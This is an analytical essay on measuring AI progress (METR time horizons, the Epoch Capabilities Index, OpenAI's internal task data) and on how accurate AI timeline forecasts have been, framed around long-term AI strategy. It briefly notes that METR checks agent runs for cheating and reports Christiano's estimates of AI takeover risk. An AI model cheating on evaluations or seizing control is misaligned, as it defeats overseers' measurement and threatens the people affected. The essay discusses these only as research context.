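Scholars of international relations worry instead that even a well-designed grand strategy might have little effect on what governments do. In *The Grandiosity of Grand Strategy*, Richard Betts (2019) argued that people expect too much of grand strategy. Governments improvise and compromise, and their actions often look like a coherent design only in retrospect, as is partly true of containment.

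In *The End of Grand Strategy*, Daniel Drezner, Ronald Krebs and Randall Schweller (2020) argued that a grand strategy works best when leaders know who holds power in the world, the public broadly agrees on national goals, and political institutions are stable. They thought the United States had lost all three. Power had spread to many kinds of actors, voters were polarised and distrusted experts, and each president could undo the last one's work. They recommended making more decisions locally and moving in small steps.

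Their conditions are, if anything, harder to meet for AI. Private companies hold much of the relevant power, the leading model changes every few months, and experts disagree about whether the main danger is China, terrorists or the technology itself. Plan A's agreement would have to last from 2029 to 2040, so it must survive at least the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each one, it has a 64% chance of surviving both, which leaves a 36% chance of collapse from the elections alone. Under the less pessimistic of the two sets of assumptions used earlier, the agreement is worth making only if the chance of collapse is below about 11%.

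Small steps work well if mistakes show up quickly and people can correct them, as in the smallpox campaign. They are much riskier if one mistake could be permanent. A government that learned to contain dangerous AI by trial and error might not be able to recover from its first mistake. This risk justifies agreeing in advance only on the few decisions that nobody could reverse, such as whether to let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and leaving the rest to people who can see what is happening at the time.

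The critics' case is also strongest against grand strategy as a detailed plan. A general principle can survive a change of government more easily because it leaves so much open. Republican and Democratic presidents disagreed widely about how to apply containment but kept to it for four decades. However, a looser principle may rule out very little. Almost everyone would support "Keep humans in control of AI", including governments racing each other to develop it.

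Policies can also last because governments build them into institutions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and American presidents of both parties have kept the country in it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the US Senate never ratified, lasted less than three years before an American president withdrew. Two cases are weak evidence, and it would be very hard to get a polarised Senate to approve a treaty on AI. But if a strategy for AI has to last a decade, it should probably focus less on specifying what every actor ought to do and more on creating laws, inspectorates and treaty bodies that a new president would find difficult to abolish.

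## How fast AI capabilities are rising

Laws, inspectorates and treaty bodies take years to create, so the people planning them need to know roughly how much AI will have improved by the time these are ready. Improvement is hard to measure because capability has no natural unit. A model that scores 80% on a test isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40%, and a test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum.

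*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from history to astronomy. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and its GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. They can't legitimately score much higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers call such a benchmark "saturated" and replace it with a harder one. On one successor, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Because this test is harder, that 44.7% can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU.

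METR and Epoch AI have each tried to put old and new models on the same scale. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores.

### Capability in hours of human work

The method behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins with people. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so two people who took one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates. It then runs the AI model on each task six times, checks the attempts for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

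p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p(t) is 80%.

For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. As tasks shorten over that range, the odds of success rise from even to 4 to 1, so β is ln 4 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41. Halving the task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^0.41, or about 1.5.

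| Task length | Odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 h 38 min | 1 to 1.5 | 40% |
| 4 h 49 min | even | 50% |
| 2 h 25 min | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 h 12 min | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 27 min | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Success rates fall very slowly as tasks get longer, so small errors in measuring them cause large errors in the estimated time horizon. A model that succeeded 10 percentage points more often on tasks of around five hours would have roughly twice the horizon.

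A model's horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. People often misread it as how long an AI can work by itself, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and a model's chances on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

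The critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that reliability has been the main problem with this kind of AI and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects the same at higher levels, but that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon, for example, would be about seven seconds if the fitted curve held that far.

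### How the task set ran out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

Later data supported this, though the estimated speed-up depends on the tasks as well as the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The horizon's doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year, which would call for very different plans. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, rather than 131. Much of that difference arose because one version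 of GPT-4 did 57% worse on the new set and GPT-5 did 55% better, although neither model had changed.

The next problem was that models began to solve the hardest tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice the figure for the leading model two months earlier, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes, and its longest tasks took people only about 30 hours. Because the model failed so few of the longest tasks, the results barely limited the upper end of the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. Nobody could therefore tell whether the apparent jump was real.

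In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but it is hard to time people on them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. Even in the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

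In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement.

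### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require anyone to time people. It borrows item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the scores it has, then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

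The formula puts old and new benchmarks on the same scale by using models that took both. In an invented example with a slope of 1, an old benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A scores 27% on it, which gives a capability of −1, and model B scores 88%, which gives 2. B scores only 12% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark, which gives a capability of 5. C is as far ahead of B as B is ahead of A, although A never took the new test and C would have scored over 99% on the old one. The comparison requires at least one model, here B, with a useful score on both tests.

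The best score measured by Epoch has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain takes about four months at the usual rate, but GPT-6 Astra had come out only in September. One model is weak evidence that the trend has changed, although OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2's score. OpenAI's own index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, but this rate isn't directly comparable with Epoch's because the index uses a different mix of benchmarks, some of them private.

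As a rule of thumb, a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. This match is weaker support for the rule than it seems, because the rule was derived from models METR had already measured. Still, forecasters can use the rule to extend the time-horizon chart beyond what METR's tasks can measure, and much of the current argument starts from those extensions.

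*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a deeper objection to any talk of a rate. It argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal units, the way each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. The ECI's units come from the assumption that scores follow the S-shaped curve above. Someone could stretch the scale for C, adjust the curve to match, and fit the same scores equally well, but progress that had looked steady would now be speeding up. Hours of human work are a real unit, but going from one hour to two may be a much smaller advance than going from one month to two, or a larger one.

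I think this is right, and it rules out some popular claims, such as that AI is "objectively" accelerating because a line on a chart bends upwards. It matters less for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work, because that prediction can be expressed in months whatever the chart's scale, provided the tasks on the chart resemble the work.

### Sixteen minutes or seventeen weeks

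Estimates of what AI could do by late 2026 differed enormously. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, gives 17 hours of human work as the last reading before METR's benchmark reached its limit, and mentions studies that suggest 17 weeks or more. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the figure at 16 minutes for real research tasks inside OpenAI.

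Part of the difference is that Mollick's 17 hours is for 50% success and Naam's 16 minutes is for 80%. But Naam, a technology writer, also compares figures at the same success rate. Using the ECI to extend METR's 80% horizon to the newest models gives a figure 33 times as long as the one he calculates for OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the nine minutes he finds at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving, although he praises the people who made them.

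His evidence comes from the companies' records of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) bases its figures on an AI classifier that examines researchers' sessions with coding agents, judges whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is unclear. Over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

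The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finish the job unaided.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

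OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reported. The effect could be large. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the work, with coding as the rest, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI also said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work. If they save their hardest problems for the newest model, the figures will understate its progress.

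Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tried six models, including the two that top its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A lower level or a slower rate

Naam claims that AI is much less capable at real work than the charts imply, and that it is improving more slowly. These two claims have very different consequences.

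The first is well supported, and METR mostly agrees with it. The people METR times are new to the task, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions, and a program marks the answers. METR has found that agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the result as a whole. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

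Most of these criticisms wouldn't change the estimated rate of progress. If METR's testers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that gets worse as tasks get longer would change the doubling time. METR can't rule out such an error because it has estimates rather than timings for most of its long tasks.

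A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI performance on real work improved as fast as METR's trend since 2023, it would stay about 22 months behind the benchmark, and planners could add that delay to their dates. If it improves more slowly, the gap will keep widening and no fixed correction will work.

Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's two bands of tasks allow a rough check. The calculation below places each band at its geometric midpoint (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes) and, for each month, draws the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates.

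| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% horizon** | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| **80% horizon** | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

On real work at OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents could complete with 50% success grew nearly as fast as METR's benchmark trend, which doubles about every four months. The length they could complete with 80% success hardly grew. Both sides could therefore be reading the same data correctly. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more dependable on short ones.

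The second row is very fragile, though, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be about 32 minutes, and the doubling time would fall from 19 months to a little over five. Oddly, a worse result on long tasks would imply a longer 80% horizon. Two points establish little about a third one far away, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes may be partly luck.

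An 80% standard is also sensitive to failures that aren't the agent's fault. If one request in five were impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect agent couldn't exceed 80%. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for this and for broken tools, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement. In METR's data, a similar shortfall at 80% was temporary. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. A few months later, by Naam's account, Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80%.

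The gap in level is real and large, probably a factor in the tens at 80% success. The evidence for a slower rate is much weaker, because it covers a few months at one company, during which the mix of tasks was changing.

### What would settle the dispute

The best test would give old and new models the same real tasks. A company could randomly sample its researchers' upcoming work, including tasks they wouldn't normally give to an agent, and have people who know the project estimate how long each task should take. Colleagues would then grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the benchmark horizon stayed about 33 times the real one across model generations, the disagreement would be only about how long the real horizon is. If the ratio kept growing, Naam would also be right about the real horizon's growth rate.

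Measuring a success rate of 35% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take a sample of about 2,200 tasks. The sample would also need plenty of tasks under half an hour, since the task length at which the success rate is 80% seems to be in that range. A large AI company has enough tasks for this, but an outside evaluator would need access to them.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR assigned the models at random, so participants' choice of model could not skew the comparison. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot tested only one task with a clear numerical goal, and benchmarks are already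 least misleading for that kind of work.

The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and AI agents are equally good value, so it doesn't need a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR finds this budget by comparing what each has to spend to get the same improvement. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though this estimate is very uncertain. The six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Because the measure includes the cost of experiments and of running the AI, an agent can't score well just by making thousands of expensive attempts.

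Progress on work that depends on judgement will be the hardest to track. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. This result shows how well the models did at the time, but nobody can measure their rate of improvement until a model designs a useful test.

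## How reliable forecasts of AI have been

Planners also need to know when AI will reach particular milestones, but some respected forecasts of when AI will outdo people at most intellectual work differ by more than twenty years. Forecasters' past accuracy helps somewhat in deciding whom to believe, although most of the forecasts that can be checked so far covered only a few years.

### Five ways to make a forecast

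Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to a level that represents the milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) did this for an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making the company's programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. But Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up was 1.04, and starting from there would take 8.9 doublings and give a date in spring 2030. Errors in this method usually come from the starting point, the shape of the curve, or the level chosen to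 represent the milestone.

Other forecasters build models from assumed causes. They write equations for how the inputs to progress interact, including computing power, researchers and AI's own help with research. They then run the model many times with different values to get a spread of dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes its own model and several earlier ones. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median of 2050 for transformative AI. Tom Davidson's later model first gave 2040 for AGI, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than expected. These models typically go wrong in their structure, and such errors are hard to notice because a wrong equation gives dates that look as precise as those from a right one.

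Surveys report the median answer of many specialists to the same question. Most specialists have thought little about when AGI will arrive, so the wording strongly affects their answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. A median also doesn't show how unsure people are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

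Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They typically start from how often similar things have happened, adjust for the details of the case, and revise their estimates as news comes in. This method works less well when nothing similar has happened. AI systems now make such forecasts too. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports meeting a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This skill may not carry over to questions that take decades to settle.

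A written scenario is a story about the future. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, drawing on trends and about 25 tabletop exercises, then scrapped the result and did it again. A story can show how events might affect one another, but added detail makes it less likely to come true. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

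### Scoring the panels

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts over four months, as Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* One event they considered was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' score is

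(0.023 − 1)² = 0.95,

and the experts' is 0.84. Both are far worse than a coin flip's, but one bad score doesn't make someone a bad forecaster. If a person gives a 2.3% chance to each of 1,000 events and 23 of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated. She will score 0.95 on those 23 and average 0.02 overall.

The institute's more recent panels have also underestimated AI. The median expert in the work by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. In November 2026, one year into that period, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that was found with Claude. Understanding AI reported the proof that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

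The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' predictions of the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

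Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected AGI soon did better on some questions, but not on all.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
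| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts have been accurate about test scores and much less accurate about AI's effects on the world. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later, and two people can expect the same scores but disagree completely about what they mean. A good record on next year's benchmarks therefore doesn't show who is right about AGI.

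Simple hit rates are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether 48% is a good result, because that depends on how bold the predictions were.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw that models would reason step by step in writing, that developers would get better answers by letting models compute for longer, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would restrict chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some errors in the forecast. The export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also predicted a rise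 in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

Both wrong dates were later than the actual ones. This is an impressive record, although the people praising it were Kokotajlo's collaborators, and the 2021 post became famous because it did well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it had an audience before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

The AI Futures Project has graded the AI 2027 scenario twice, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and in its August update. The scenario's leading company is fictional, so the graders mostly compared it with OpenAI.

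| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months |
| AI assistants can order food and shop, but few people use them | Correct |
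| Best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months, on Epoch's index |
| China's government consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026 | Probably not |

The first miss was large relative to the predicted gain. Scores started at 72%, and the scenario predicted they would rise 13 points, but they rose 2.5.

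The first review estimated overall progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, which would move the start to the end of 2027. In August the project raised its estimate to 70–90%.

Both percentages depend on choices the graders made. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the graph the project originally shared, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected graph. Summarizing progress as a single pace also assumes that events will follow the order in the story, only sooner or later. The predicted Chinese consolidation, which has not happened, is a different kind of error, and it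 matters more to someone planning a treaty than an error of a few points on a software test.

### Why the dates moved

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have recorded their median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first two rows below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

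| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved later mainly because the project rebuilt its model in December 2025. With Lifland's central estimates, the old model predicted a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from AI speeding up its own development less in the new model. This was partly because the old model had a bug and ignored that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments use. Revised estimates added the last year, and only 0.6 of that year came from measured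 progress being slower than expected.

Many newspapers misread the change. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034 and for automated coding from 2027 to the 2030s. But 2027 had been the group's most likely single year, not its median. The median was later because the group gave some probability to AGI taking decades. The new dates also came from running the model with Lifland's estimates, but reporters attributed them to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about three years.

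The shortening in April was based more on evidence. METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, and the latest models continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings his date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

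The biggest change in forecasts came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI's own help. In the project's response, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research entirely, moved from about 2030 to 2027. The whole team now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

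Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to trends speeding up as much as they did, so a large revision was reasonable. But the revision depends heavily on one report about one company, and Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning about how much of the speed-up AI had caused. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and that many forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have accounted for months earlier.

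### A one-in-three chance within a year, or 2050

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He once argued that AI's takeoff would be slow. In the lectures collected in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is a high risk of AI taking over within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. If companies build AI as fast as they can, he thinks the chance of a takeover is about 50%. He says any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no model or set of similar cases to calculate it from.

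Christiano also made a capability forecast, which is easier to score. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), he thinks that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May, was far more cautious. It forecast when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

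These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Among experts, the conditional chance was 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions, but the adjustment makes the gap with Christiano's forecast even wider.

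Some of the disagreement comes from different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at only one job, and a company could keep it secret. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, and panellists were asked when most of them would agree that it existed. An AI might therefore automate AI research several years before most panellists agreed that AGI existed. This doesn't explain the gap with Christiano, since superintelligence is a higher standard than the panel's. The panel did answer months before METR's report and before the many AI results in mathematics in October, which Christiano thinks surpassed the previous decade's advances.

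Forecasters also give trends different weight. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the model predicted an automated coder in about 2029 if growth in time horizons kept accelerating, 2030 if it was exponential at the faster recent rate, and 2034 if it was exponential at the long-run rate. People who doubt that benchmarks measure useful work can accept any of these curves and still expect AGI much later. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's original trend was little guide to AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Naam has since criticized such extrapolations on similar grounds.

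The hardest disagreement to resolve is about bottlenecks. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's argument that machine learning could soon advance as suddenly as mathematics did. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also gets much more investment. Kokotajlo thinks most supposed limits of current methods have been overcome one after another. He takes more seriously the limits that models don't keep learning on the job as people do and that they need far more data than people do, but he doubts that either must be solved before AI can dramatically speed up research. Someone who thinks solving either is essential and far off could reasonably add a decade or more to their forecast.

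### Planning without a reliable date

Planners can often make decisions with only a range of dates. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety inspectorate started then would take 18 months to set up, cost $1 billion, and prevent $20 billion of harm if automated coders had arrived by the time it was ready. Starting it would be worthwhile if the chance of arrival by mid-2027 was above 5%. Lifland put that chance at 10%, although his median was more than six years away. The median matters much less here than the chance of early arrival, and forecasters whose medians differ by several years may still agree about what to do.

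A government can use warning signs to decide when to change its plans, provided it chooses them beforehand. The AI Futures Project watches how much AI speeds up programmers, how fast AI companies' revenue grows, and how time horizons change. Kokotajlo said in advance that he would move his forecast dates earlier if revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. But he worried that METR would have practically given up measuring time horizons by 2027, and that people might then be unable to distinguish steady growth from an explosion. The best evidence is increasingly inside the companies, so governments that want a warning will need access to it.

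Conditional forecasts estimate what would follow if something else happened first. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This separates disagreement about whether AI will perform that well on the tasks from disagreement about whether that performance would matter. A regulator can also prepare a response to a particular result without knowing when it will come. But nobody can score the forecast if the condition is never met.

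### What 2027 could settle

Impressive new models alone won't show much about whose forecast is right, because both sides expect them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027. But it also expected that by then AI would roughly double the speed of research engineering and complete a full day's engineering task more than half the time.

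The short forecasts would become most credible if a leading company's AI began to choose, run and interpret its own research at least as well as the company's best people. A second outside investigation would also support them strongly if it found progress still accelerating, well beyond twice the old rate. The longer forecasts would become more credible if the speed-up levelled off at about twice the old rate, Epoch's index returned to its earlier pace of about 14 points a year, and agents still couldn't reliably finish an hour of real work inside AI companies.

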